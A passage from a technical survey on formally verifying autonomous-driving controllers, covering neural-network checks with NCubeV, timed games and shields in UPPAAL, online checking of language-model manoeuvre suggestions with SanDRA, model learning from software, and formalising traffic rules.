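| 17.2 m or less | No action is sure to prevent a collision |
| 17.2 to 20.2 m | Brake |
| 20.2 to 21.0 m | Brake or keep its speed |
| More than 21.0 m | Any |

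An allowed action taken at a gap above 17.2 m leads to another state from which B can still brake in time. So if the network never chooses a forbidden action in any such state, it never causes a collision, however long the journey. NCubeV only has to check one decision at a time, because the proof covers what happens between decisions.

In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states in which the first network's actions were unsafe. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Cars in the training simulator rarely braked hard, so the network had not learned to account for it.

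The researchers trained the second network with much more frequent emergency stops and reduced it to two layers of 16 neurons. It then drove 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. NCubeV nevertheless found 11,059 unsafe regions that those runs had not revealed, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. A few of the simulated crashes happened even when the controlled car braked fully, because the simulator's time step was too coarse, but nearly all the crashes that the network caused remained with a finer step.

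*On the road again safely (2025)* applies statistical model checking to the same case study. This method can estimate how often such failures occur but cannot list them all.

### What a bounded horizon means for liveness

A tool that analyzes a car's motion over 10 seconds can prove that the car reaches a goal within that time. This also proves a liveness property of the form A<>, that the car eventually reaches the goal on every run, for the starting states checked. If the check fails, liveness remains undecided, because the car might still arrive after 11 seconds. For lane changes, no time horizon is long enough to prove liveness unless the engineer assumes that a gap in traffic appears by some deadline.

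The leads-to property requires even more, because the car must succeed every time it has a lane change to make. A single check covers only runs from its own starting states. It extends to unlimited time if every state the car can end in is also a starting state, because the same argument then applies again. A controller that keeps a steady distance might meet this condition, but a car in changing traffic usually would not unless the starting set also included the new traffic.

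Another way is to divide the state space into cells. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that unrolling the control loop covers a limited time, whereas a discrete abstraction allows reasoning about runs of any length. For each cell, a tool calculates which cells the car can enter next. This gives a finite graph, which a model checker can search for a loop where the car never changes lanes. If there is no such loop, the liveness result also holds for the real car, provided that the graph includes every step the real car can take and the model of the car has no timelocks. As with other abstractions, the search may find a loop that no real car could follow. Smaller cells can remove such loops, but the number of cells grows quickly.

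### Perception has no specification

In the cruise-control and highway checks, the network receives correct distances and speeds, whereas a camera supplies an array of pixels. To prove that a detector is correct, an engineer would need a formula that is true of exactly those arrays that show a car. Nobody has such a formula, which is why developers train detectors on labelled images. The labels define the right answer only for those images.

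A tool can check whether small changes to a given image alter a detector's output. This check is useful because, as Sasaki and colleagues note, barely visible changes can make a network misclassify an image. But it shows only that the output is stable near that image, not that it is correct, so a detector that consistently misses a grey lorry in fog would pass.

Proofs about the whole car therefore assume an error model. Suppose the detector can miss a car in at most three images in a row. Then a controller that waits until the detector has reported the target space empty in four consecutive images never moves into a space that a car occupied in all four. A timed automaton can represent this assumption with a counter that limits consecutive misses, and UPPAAL can check every pattern of misses within the limit. The assumption can fail, though, because fog can hide a car for much longer than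 three images.

Developers can estimate detection errors from data. Manas and colleagues describe conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A controller could plan for every answer in the set. One method combines related questions, such as what kind of road user is present, where it is and what it is doing. It reduced the sets' size by up to 80% while keeping the guarantee.

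The guarantee holds on average over data similar to the calibration data. If each set contains the truth with 99.9% probability, the chance of at least one error in 50 images, or 5 seconds of driving at ten images a second, could be as high as 5%. Errors tend to occur in successive images, because whatever hides a car in one image usually hides it in the next. A closed-loop proof based on these sets applies only to runs in which every set contains the truth.

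Another approach replaces the camera with a network that generates images. Akinwande and colleagues tested an emergency braking system, first studied by Cai, Fan and Bak, in which a car approaches a stationary obstacle. The generator receives the distance to the obstacle and four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01 that vary the image. The braking network receives this image and the car's speed 20 times a second. Together, the two networks calculate a braking force from a distance and a speed, so the tool needs no definition of what an obstacle looks like.

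Cai and colleagues divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into a grid of 10,000 cells. They ran 5,000 simulations per cell to look for crashes, then tried to prove the remaining cells safe, but 3,868 stayed undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled 1,116 of these, leaving more than a quarter of the grid undecided. One of their three methods works without analysing the network, because drag slows the car even without braking, so a slow car far enough from the obstacle stops in time whatever the network does.

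A cell proved safe is safe only for images the generator can produce. Glare, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar obstacle may lie outside that range, and showing that the generator covers real camera images would require the specification that is missing. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead addresses errors in the estimated state.

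### After retraining

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights, so each retrained version would need to be checked again. Because the same weights affect the response to many inputs, retraining to correct one mistake can cause another elsewhere. Driving companies retrain often. Waymo, for example, describes a continuous cycle in which software flags poor driving, engineers retrain the models, and the company tests them in simulation before releasing them.

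Much of the other work remains valid. In the highway study, the researchers used the same proof for both networks and had to repeat only the search through the network. The second search took 1.9 hours, even though the network had just 32 neurons in its two layers. If LCP controls every reservation and a network only chooses when to claim a lane, the collision result does not depend on the network's weights.

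Old counterexamples make a quick first test of a new network. If the network still chooses an unsafe action in any of the 11,059 regions, the developers can reject it without a full search. Passing this test does not show that the network is safe in other states.

An engineer can also plan for small changes to the network by allowing for a disturbance in the original proof. If the proof allows an error of up to 0.2 m/s² in the acceleration command, it also covers any new network whose output always stays within 0.2 m/s² of the old one's. The engineer still has to prove that the outputs stay this close for all relevant inputs. This is another network-verification problem, but it doesn't involve the car's motion or a time horizon.

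Training can make repeated verification faster. The two robot networks in the ARCH competition are the same size, but the developers trained the standard one on single points and the robust one on whole sets of states. CORA verified the robust one about 180 times faster.

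## Synthesised strategies and shields for learned controllers

The search through the first highway network found thousands of unsafe decisions, and the retrained network also had thousands. An engineer can avoid this cycle by first computing every action that is safe in each state, then letting a learning program choose only among those actions. The computation treats traffic as a game between the car's controller and its environment, which includes the other drivers.

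### Winning a timed game

A timed game is a timed automaton that divides its actions between two players, the controller and the environment. UPPAAL draws the controller's edges as solid lines and the environment's as dashed lines. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines a strategy as a rule that gives the controller a set of permitted actions after each history of the game. A strategy is winning if it always permits at least one action and every run it permits meets the goal, whatever the environment does. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it permits every run that any other winning strategy permits. When the goal is only to avoid bad states, the strategy needs only the current state, not the full history.

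Suppose car E is on a slip road and wants to merge ahead of car B. In each turn E picks an action, and then B either keeps the gap between them or closes it by one cell of road. Merging takes two turns, and the cars crash if the gap reaches zero before E finishes. E can stop only in the first half of the slip road. After that, it hits the barrier if it waits another turn.

| State | Situation | E's actions and where they can lead |
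|---|---|---|
| Start | First half, gap of 3 | Merge: Wide. Wait: End3 or End2. Stop: Stopped |
| End3 | Second half, gap of 3 | Merge: Wide. Wait: Crash |
| End2 | Second half, gap of 2 | Merge: Wide or Narrow. Wait: Crash |
| Wide | Half across, gap of 2 or 3 | Finish: Merged |
| Narrow | Half across, gap of 1 | Finish: Merged or Crash |
| Stopped | Standing on the slip road | Stay: Stopped. Set off: Start |
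| Merged | In the new lane | Drive on: Merged |

To find the winning states, a program works backwards from Crash. It begins with all seven states in the table and removes any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set:

1. In Narrow, the only action might lead to Crash, so the program removes Narrow.
2. In End2, waiting leads to Crash and merging might lead to Narrow, so it removes End2.
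3. Each of the other five states still has an action that is sure to stay inside the set, so the program stops.

The result is a fixed point, the largest set W of safe states such that

W = {s : for some action a, every state that a can lead to from s is in W}.

The maximally permissive strategy allows every action that is sure to keep the game in W. In Start, E may merge or stop but may not wait. Waiting causes no crash in that turn, but B could close the gap and leave E in End2, from which E can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash. An ordinary safety query on this model would fail because some runs end in Crash, while solving the game shows which choices to remove.

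With clocks, a winning state can become a losing one just because time passes. Suppose the slip road ends 7 seconds after E enters it and E needs up to 4 seconds to stop. If clock x starts on entry and no gap appears, E has to start braking by x = 3, so the winning part of that location is the zone x ≤ 3. UPPAAL Tiga, a branch of UPPAAL for timed games, computes such zones for queries that start with `control:`, such as `control: A[] not E.Crash`.

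### Deriving the lane-change protocol

Hilscher and colleagues designed the claim-and-reserve protocol by hand. In 2017, Bochmann, Hilscher and colleagues derived the protocol's central rule by a similar backward computation, without clocks, in *Synthesizing and Verifying Controllers for Multi-Lane Traffic Maneuvers*. They started from a simpler protocol without claims, in which a car reserves the new lane, crosses, and gives up the old lane.

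Suppose cars A and F overlap lengthwise and drive on either side of an empty lane. Each has either reserved that lane or not, which gives four joint states. The state in which both have reserved it is a failure. If only one car can act at a time, removing the two steps that lead into the failure state prevents it. A car may then reserve a lane only if its reservation would not overlap another. In such a model, this rule ensures safety without claims.

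Real cars decide independently, so A and F might both find the lane free and reserve it at the same instant. Each car's controller can block only that car's actions, so the only way to prevent simultaneous reservations is to forbid each car from reserving the lane even when it is free. Neither car then ever changes lanes. Without claims, the protocol therefore has no useful controller once cars can act simultaneously.

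Bochmann and colleagues then added claims and repeated the computation with simultaneous moves. This time it produced a working rule, which lets a car turn its claim into a reservation only if no other car has claimed or reserved overlapping space. LCP makes the same check, so its safety does not depend on the 2011 proof's assumption that cars act one at a time. As with delayed messages, each claim has to last long enough for every nearby car to notice it.

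Simultaneous moves also revealed that a fast car already in the target lane could come too close from behind just as A makes its reservation. Bochmann and colleagues prevent this with a safety margin at both ends of the space that A checks. The margin depends on the largest difference in speed and on how long a car takes to read the others' reservations. If these are 5 m/s and 0.1 seconds, a car can gain half a metre between reading and acting.

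A second algorithm derived the messages a car sends to a helper car when cars cannot measure each other's braking distances. The helper only reports its safety distance, and the car changing lanes makes the decision, which is simpler than the 2011 design. However, synthesis is undecidable in general when several controllers each control only their own part of a system. A synthesised controller can also be so restrictive that it is useless, and the one for lane changes does not guarantee that a requested lane change ever happens.

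### A cruise controller from UPPAAL Stratego

Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist added speed to the game in *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). They used UPPAAL Stratego, which combines Tiga's game solving with reinforcement learning. Aalborg University's *Safe and Optimal Cruise Control* explains the model, in which a car called Ego follows a car called Front. Once a second, Ego chooses whether to accelerate, keep its speed or brake, and then Front makes the same kind of choice. Both cars can also reverse.

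Timed games cannot represent continuously changing speeds, so the model rounds speeds and distance to whole numbers. After each second, it updates both speeds and adds the average of the old and new relative speeds to the distance. This average gives the true change in distance if acceleration stays constant throughout the second, and it is a whole number as long as every acceleration is even. In simulations, the whole-number values matched the continuous ones at every full second.

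Between full seconds the two can differ. If the relative speed changes from −2 to 2 during a second, the distance is the same at the start and end of that second but half a unit shorter in the middle. The safety goal requires a distance of more than 5, which leaves room for such dips.

When Ego chose its actions at random, the distance fell to 5 or less within 100 seconds in about 85% of runs. Tiga's method found a strategy that prevents this whatever Front does. The strategy is safe but not necessarily useful, because it also allows Ego to stay parked or drive backwards. Stratego then learned which of the permitted actions keep the cars closest together over 100 seconds. This reduced the average distance from 138 to 24, and the safety proof still applied because learning could only pick actions already shown to be safe.

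### CommonUppRoad

In *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control*, the researchers built the game themselves. *CommonUppRoad* (Gu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) generates such games automatically from CommonRoad, an open-source collection of driving scenarios, almost 4,000 of which come from recorded traffic. It turns roads, fixed obstacles and the destination into constants, which do not add to the number of states, and represents the controlled car and moving obstacles with ready-made automata. Two functions, collide() and offroad(), test whether the car is too close to an obstacle or has left the road, taking the car's shape and direction into account.

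Gu and colleagues converted ten scenarios and ran three queries on each, using a laptop. They limited each run to ten time units and placed the car close enough to its destination to arrive in that time.

| Task | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Find one run without a collision or leaving the road | 0.004 s | 3.2 s |
| Compute a permissive safe strategy | 0.054 s | 28.9 s |
| Learn to reach the destination under that strategy | 1.3 s | 24.6 s |

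All three queries succeeded in every scenario. Moving obstacles came near the car on its way to the destination only in the scenario with the longest times. The short limit also weakens the safety result. The model returns to its initial state when the time reaches ten, so a car that would hit a wall at time eleven counts as safe.

In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues increased both the time limit and the distance to the destination in one scenario. The time to compute the safe strategy grew exponentially with the limit, while the time for learning under that strategy grew only linearly. The permissive strategy again allowed pointless behaviour. At a junction where the car should turn left, it could wait until almost the end of the run, or go straight on and turn back later.

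The alternative is to learn without a safe strategy and verify the result afterwards. UPPAAL first trains a controller by simulation. It then uses an A[] query to check whether the controller never collides or leaves the road, and an A<> query to check whether it always reaches the destination. If either check fails, the engineer allows more training runs and tries again. The last round was faster than computing the safe strategy, but the published times leave out the failed rounds. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the whole process can take longer, but recommend it for models too large to solve as a game.

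A car trained under the safe strategy may still fail to reach its destination if training is too short or the reward is badly chosen. The A<> query is therefore still necessary, although the A[] query is not.

### From strategies to shields

A permissive strategy can also serve as a shield, a component that blocks or replaces the unsafe actions of another controller, such as a neural network. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) construct shields from timed automata with UPPAAL Tiga and distinguish two kinds. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield corrects the controller's choice if it is unsafe.

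Bloem and colleagues prove that their post-shield enforces the specification for any controller. It intervenes only if the controller's action or any further delay would leave the winning states. The delay condition matters when a network fails to respond in time. If E has not chosen an action by x = 3 on the 7-second slip road, the shield has to brake. They also construct shields that return control to the original controller within a set time after an error. In their experiments, a post-shield corrected a learning program that controlled a platoon of cars, both during and after training.

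Controllers usually perform better when they train with the shield in place than when it is added afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on a cruise-control problem. The controller trained with a pre-shield had a 39% lower cost than one that trained freely and received a post-shield later, because the post-shield kept overriding behaviour the controller had already learned. Penalising unsafe actions during training, without any shield, reduced violations but did not guarantee safety.

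### Grids and samples

For cars with realistic dynamics, a program can divide the possible distances and speeds into a grid and play the game on its cells. An action is safe in a cell if every cell it can lead to is winning. Finding every cell an action can lead to is difficult because reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable in general. Brorholt and colleagues instead simulate each action from evenly spaced points in the cell and record where the simulations end.

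Sampling is fast but can miss a dangerous transition between the sampled points, so the resulting shield is not proven safe. In a test on a model of a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in the air, sampling took 19 minutes to produce a shield for a grid of 3.6 million cells, with four sample points per dimension. JuliaReach, which bounds all possible outcomes instead of sampling them, took 41 hours for the same grid, but its shield is safe by construction.

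Brorholt and colleagues tested the sampled shields with a controller that chose actions at random, because a well-trained one might seldom attempt anything unsafe. The ball's shield failed with a coarser grid and only two sample points per dimension. For cruise control, they divided the states into 1.5 million cells, and the computation took between 13 and 36 minutes depending on the number of samples. They found no unsafe run and concluded with 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe, which allows for up to five unsafe runs in a million.

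*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) builds the sampling method into UPPAAL and merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions. For the bouncing ball, merging reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions, which form a decision tree small enough for an on-board computer. Unlike a tree trained to imitate a network, this tree always permits the same actions as the original cells. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, so, with 99% confidence, the probability of an unsafe run is at most 0.053%. The corresponding safety level is 99.947%, although the paper's results table gives 99.47%.

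Grids grow quickly with the number of cars, and a central shield for a platoon of ten cars, nine of them controlled, would have been far too large. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) instead computes a shield for a single car, which took 6.5 seconds, and applies it to each of the nine controlled cars.

In recent work, Cano and colleagues extend shields to enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a state records only a car's position, the game can calculate these from earlier positions. With time steps of 1, the acceleration at step t is s_t − 2s_(t−1) + s_(t−2). A limit on jerk involves four successive positions, but they prove that the shield has to store only three, because each possible next position supplies the fourth. On a road with 100 positions, this reduces the number of full-length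 histories from 100 million to one million. The shield is exact for the grid, but whether it protects a real car depends on how well the grid represents the car's motion.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee. Each permitted action keeps the system in the safe set with probability at least 1 − ε. The method again works with any learning algorithm, but the risk adds up over many decisions, as it does with conformal prediction. With ε = 0.001 and ten decisions a second, the guaranteed probability of staying in the safe set falls to about 37% after 100 seconds.

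### Checking manoeuvres on the road

A shield computed in advance has to cover every traffic situation in its model. An online check considers only the current situation, so it can use the actual road and the cars that the sensors detect. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this idea to a large language model that chooses manoeuvres. The language model receives a written description of the traffic and ranks up to three combinations of actions, such as "accelerate and change to the right lane".

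SanDRA translates each combination into a temporal-logic formula and calculates which states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. If this set becomes empty before the end of the planning period, the manoeuvre is impossible and SanDRA tries the next combination. If every combination fails, or the language model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe plan.

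In one scenario, a car was approaching a junction at 7.7 m/s and the user had asked it to drive faster. The top two suggestions from the language model GPT-4o were to change to the right lane, either while accelerating or at constant speed. SanDRA rejected both because of the vehicle ahead and accepted the third suggestion, to slow down and stay in the lane. When the check also included three German traffic rules, SanDRA rejected the third suggestion too, and the fail-safe plan stopped the car.

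The check is more reliable at rejecting manoeuvres than at accepting them. SanDRA calculates a set that may be larger than the true one, so an empty set means the manoeuvre cannot be performed safely, but a non-empty set does not prove that it can. For safety over unlimited time, Lin and colleagues rely on the fail-safe plan, which must always be able to bring the car to a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.

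The predictions of other drivers' behaviour made a large difference. Lin and colleagues simulated three kinds of dense motorway traffic, with 30 runs of six seconds for each:

| Prediction of other cars | Traffic rules in the check | Runs without a collision | Decisions that used the fail-safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | No | 73–83% | 7% |
| Most likely path | Yes | 97–100% | 25–26% |
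| All positions the model allows | No | 100% | 4–8% |
| All positions the model allows | Yes | 100% | 26–27% |

Adding the traffic rules to the safest predictions shortened the distance travelled by 16 to 25%, partly because many runs began with the car too close to the one in front. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so the runs used strong braking in place of the fail-safe plan. They therefore do not test that plan, which the proof depends on.

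On average, the safety check took 0.03 seconds and GPT-4o took 5.6 seconds to answer. Checking all 12 possible combinations without a language model was faster than waiting for that answer. The language model affects how the car drives, but the safety argument does not depend on it.

### What the learner can no longer break

With a proved shield, the controller's internals do not matter for safety. If the car starts in a winning state and every permitted action leads to another winning state, it never reaches a bad one. The argument doesn't mention weights or training data, so developers can retrain the network or replace it without repeating the proof. But the argument is about the game, and each of the methods relies on something outside it:

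| Shield or strategy | Kind of safety result | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Aalborg University's cruise controller | Proof without a time limit | Front accelerates only as the game allows |
| Gu and colleagues' strategies | Proof for ten time units | No danger develops just after the limit |
| Bloem and colleagues' timed shields | Proof for any controller | The timed automata describe the system correctly |
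| Brorholt and colleagues' sampled shields | Statistical confidence | The test runs resemble real use |
| SanDRA with all allowed positions | Proof, using the fail-safe plan | Other drivers keep to the assumed limits |

The slip-road game shows how much such an assumption can matter. Suppose B can close the gap by two cells in a turn instead of one. If E merges from Start, the gap may shrink from 3 to 1 and then to zero before E has finished. The shield still permits this merge because the crash cannot happen in the game from which it was synthesised. If the engineer corrects the game and solves it again, the only action left in Start is to stop, and E never merges.

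Sensor errors have a similar effect. Suppose E cannot distinguish a gap of 3 from a gap of 2, and merging is safe only with the larger gap. A sound shield may permit only actions that are safe in both cases, so E again has to stop. A shield that treats the measured gap as exact would let E merge when the gap is measured as 3 but is actually 2. Errors in the model of the car also matter, because even stopping may be unsafe if E's brakes are weaker than the model assumes.

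More training cannot correct such an error, because the learner cannot take the actions that the shield wrongly forbids and can still take those it wrongly permits.

### Safe without getting anywhere

Even with a correct model, the shield does not make E merge, because it permits E to stay in Stopped in every turn. A learner that always stays there is safe. A reward for merging makes this behaviour unlikely but does not rule it out.

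A shield can also prevent progress that the learner would have made without it. Suppose a network always waits in Start and merges at the end of the slip road. Without a shield, it merges on most runs and occasionally crashes. The post-shield has to replace "wait" with "merge" or "stop". If it always picks "stop", E stops, sets off and stops again forever, and never reaches the point where the network would have merged.

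Computing a permissive strategy for liveness as well does not solve this problem, because in general none exists. E eventually succeeds whether it stops once or a hundred times before merging. A strategy that permits all such runs must let E stop any number of times. If it judges only by the current state, it has to permit stopping each time, so it also permits stopping for ever. UPPAAL Tiga can still find a particular strategy that reaches a goal, but this gives the learner less freedom. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is one example of research on shields that preserve liveness.

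A deadline avoids this difficulty by turning liveness into safety. If E has to merge within ten turns, the game can include a turn counter, and the permissive strategy forbids stopping once too few turns remain. This works on the slip road because E has a gap of 3 every time it sets off. If B could keep the gap closed, E would have no winning strategy from the start, and the shield could not permit any action.

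## Whether the checked model matches the software and the traffic rules

UPPAAL's results, like a shield's guarantee, apply to a model. To conclude that a real car has the same property, an engineer must also know that the car's software behaves like the model, that the formula expresses the intended property, and that the tool has not made a mistake.

### A module that signalled right and moved left

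Zita, Mohajerani and Fabian (2017), in *Application of formal verification to the lane change module*, examined part of the decision software for an autonomous car that was still under development. They modelled the code by hand as a state machine with variables and found faults in the model using the verification tool Supremica. Because such faults may come from mistakes in the modelling rather than in the code, they wrote unit tests that put the real code in the same situations. The code also behaved incorrectly, and corrections removed some of the faults.

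*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) describes one of these faults, which in some circumstances could make the car signal right, check the traffic on its right, and then move left. The module, written in MATLAB, receives requests from a planner to change lanes to the left or right, tracks the lane change's progress, and passes commands to the program that plans the car's path.

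Checking the UPPAAL model of LCP could not have revealed this fault, because in the model a car can reserve only the lane it has claimed, so it always moves to the side it has announced. In the actual software, the indicator direction and the movement direction were separate outputs, so they could differ.

Selvaraj and colleagues checked the requirement that the two directions agree with three tools:

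| Tool | Form of the code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supremica | State machine with 76 locations, 144 transitions and 20 variables | Found the fault in under a second, with a trace of 43 events |
| TLC, the model checker for the language TLA+ | 250 lines with 20 variables | Found the fault, with a trace of 5 steps |
| SPARK, a programming language with proof tools | New implementation with a condition before and after each procedure | Could not prove some conditions, and did not show why |

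The TLA+ trace is shorter partly because one step covers a whole function call, which the Supremica model splits into several events. With SPARK, a failed proof could mean that the code was wrong or that the tool needed more detailed conditions. But SPARK is better at finding errors such as division by zero, which are hard to include in the other two models.

The study covered one requirement of one module. It left out the sensors, the path planner and the low-level controller, whose continuous or probabilistic behaviour may need other methods. The hand-written models also have to change whenever the code does, which Selvaraj and colleagues consider a drawback in industry. *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, by Krook, Zita and colleagues, uses synthesis for the same function.

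### Automata inferred from running software

A program can also build the model by experimenting with the software. Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022) did this for the same lane-change module in *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*. The method does not need the source code, which is useful because car makers buy many modules from other companies. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that these modules often arrive as black boxes.

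One of the algorithms they used, L*, runs the software on chosen sequences of inputs and records the responses. If two sequences have given the same responses under every continuation tested so far, L* treats them as leading to the same state. The automaton is complete once it has a transition for every input from every state. L* then searches for a sequence on which the automaton and the software differ. If it finds one, it refines the automaton and repeats the process.

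The learned model contained a fault that the developers already knew was in the code. This is encouraging, because analysing a model can reveal only the faults it contains, but it does not show that the model contains every fault in the code.

Searching for differences between the automaton and the software is a form of conformance testing, and a finite number of tests can miss some. Suppose the software counts withdrawn claims and fails at the eleventh because the counter overflows. If no test contains more than ten withdrawals, L* produces an automaton without this fault. A model checker would then correctly report that the automaton is safe, although the software is not.

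Finitely many tests are enough if the engineer knows the largest number of states the software can have. A standard method goes to each state of the automaton, tries all input sequences up to a certain length, and then checks which state the software has reached. The length has to be one more than the number of states that the automaton might be missing. For an automaton with seven states and three possible inputs, this gives the following numbers of combinations:

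| States the automaton might be missing | Longest input sequence | Combinations to test, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 28 |
| 5 | 6 | 7,651 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,860,040 |

The automata that L* learns have no clocks. If the model is a timed automaton, conformance tests must also vary when inputs arrive and check when outputs appear. Suppose LCP should hold a claim for 1 second and then withdraw it if another car has claimed the same space. If the software reads other cars' claims every 0.2 seconds but bases its decision at 1 second on the reading from 0.8 seconds, it will miss a rival claim made at 0.9 seconds and reserve the lane, which the model forbids. A test with a rival claim at 0.5 seconds would not reveal this error.

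### A planner that changed during verification

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project, a motorway driving system that Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad were developing. The system's planner decides when to accelerate, brake and change lanes. Instead of modelling the software by hand, the team used a program to translate more than 1,000 lines of the planner's C++ code, the part that decides on changes to the faster lane, into the input language of the model checker nuXmv. The developers only had to label the planner's inputs and outputs in comments.

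König and colleagues wrote the model of the surrounding traffic by hand. It has three lanes and advances in steps of one second. At each step, every other car can choose a new acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s², and can start or abort a lane change. The model excludes situations in which the controlled car could not avoid a crash by staying in its lane and braking at once. The property to check was that the controlled car never touches a car in front of it.

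nuXmv found two kinds of crash:

- **Overlooked braking.** The planner considered only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car pulled out and accelerated, the planner accelerated too, although another car further ahead was braking hard.
- **Double merge.** The planner watched only its own lane and the lanes next to it. It decided to move to the middle lane, waited two seconds, and then collided with a car that had entered from the far side.

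The second crash is the conflict that claims are designed to prevent and that, according to Hilscher and colleagues, the PATH protocol does not cover. Both crashes also occurred when König and colleagues replayed the traces in a simulator with the full driving software. They acknowledge that ordinary testing could also have found these faults, but with considerably more effort.

The time nuXmv needed depended on whether it limited the number of steps it searched. A search with such a limit can find a crash but cannot prove that none exists.

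| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | About 1 minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | About 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | About 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

These times make the unbounded search look faster than it is, because they leave out runs that the team had to stop, some after weeks. They also come from a planner that still contained a fault, and proving a correct planner safe could take longer. Adding more than two other cars revealed no further faults.

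König and colleagues proved a simplified planner of about 100 lines free of such crashes after repairing both faults, but they say it is unclear what such a proof means for a real car. The model assumes perfect sensors and precise control of the car, and nobody has shown that it includes everything that can happen in real traffic. A crash in the model is easier to interpret because engineers can replay it with the real software.

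### Driving without collisions and driving lawfully

The property that König and colleagues checked covers only cars in front, so a planner could satisfy it while cutting in so closely that the car behind hits it. The safety theorem for the claim-and-reserve protocol is stricter, but it also allows a car to speed or overtake on the wrong side. UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated system to obey the traffic rules of the country it drives in, so an engineer has to express those rules as properties too.

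Vaz Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, translate rules from the UK Highway Code into timed automata. Rule 170 tells drivers to watch out for other road users, to give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and not to enter a junction until there is a large enough gap. The automaton has four locations:

| Location | Situation | Edge out |
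|---|---|---|
| L0 | Away from the junction | To L1 when the junction is closer than a set distance |
| L1 | At the junction | To L2 if there is no potential collision and no pedestrian ahead |
| L2 | Looking for a gap | To L3 if both conditions still hold and there is a safe gap; otherwise back to L1 |
| L3 | On the junction | – |

A clock keeps the duration of the check between t₁ and t₂. The conditions are formulas in an extension of MLSL. The size of a safe gap remains a parameter because it depends on the brakes, the road surface and the weather.

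Even careful translations can lose part of a rule. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign. The corresponding automaton checks that the car has detected the sign and the line, that some time passes, and that there is a gap, but it leaves stopping abstract. Without a condition that the speed is zero, a car could creep over the line and still satisfy the automaton.

A formula can also forbid lawful behaviour. Schwammberger and Vaz Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, repeat an earlier version of Rule 170 in temporal logic. Leaving out its condition that the car is watching the road, it has the form

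□ ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) → ((gap ∧ ¬crossing) U enter)),

where □ means "always" and U means "until". Suppose a gap appears, the car waits, and the gap closes a second later. The car has driven lawfully, but the formula is false because it requires every gap to last until the car enters. The simpler formula □ (enter → (gap ∧ ¬crossing)) expresses the rule's ban on entering without a gap or while someone is crossing, and allows the car to wait.

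Rules can also conflict. Vaz Alves and Schwammberger give the example of a red light, which forbids driving on, and a green arrow, which allows a turn anyway. They plan to find such conflicts by running the automata for several rules together in UPPAAL, but had not yet done so. A deadlock query would probably miss this conflict, because if both automata have to agree to every movement, the car waits for the light to change. An engineer would have to use an E<> query to check whether the car can ever turn on red. Once engineers have found a conflict, they can rank the rules by importance, an approach that Manas and colleagues describe as "rulebooks".

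Traffic law can also settle who is responsible for a crash. Pek, Zahn and Althoff check planned lane changes against rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, so that the automated car is not to blame if a collision still happens.

### One rule in MakSafe

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks driving rules using a tree of possible futures rather than a timed automaton. The tree branches wherever the controlled car can choose between actions, such as entering one lane or another, and the program evaluates each branch separately.

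Their example is a rule that the car must always be more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead. Car V1 is driving at 5 m/s towards a point where its lane splits in two. V1's front is 5 m from the split, so it has to choose a lane after 1 second. V2 is driving in the left lane, also at 5 m/s, and V3 is driving in the right lane at 2 m/s. The rear of each is 5.5 m ahead of V1's front.

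| V1's choice | Closing speed | Time to collision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane, behind V2 | 0 m/s | None at these speeds | Allowed |
| Right lane, behind V3 | 3 m/s | 1.8 s | Violation |
| Slow to 2 m/s before the split | – | V1 does not reach the split within 2 s | Allowed |

The verdicts hold only if the other cars keep their current acceleration. If V2 brakes at 8 m/s², it stops within 1.6 m and V1 hits it after 1.4 seconds, so the left lane violates the rule as well. A UPPAAL model in which V2 may brake would include this collision. MakSafe forecasts only the constant-acceleration case, which makes it fast enough to use while driving. A single check took at most about 61 microseconds, even with 50 other vehicles. Labzhaniia and colleagues have not yet proved that the program computes its zones correctly.

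The rule itself also allows a car to follow another at any distance, even 10 cm, if both travel at exactly the same speed, because the forecast then contains no collision.

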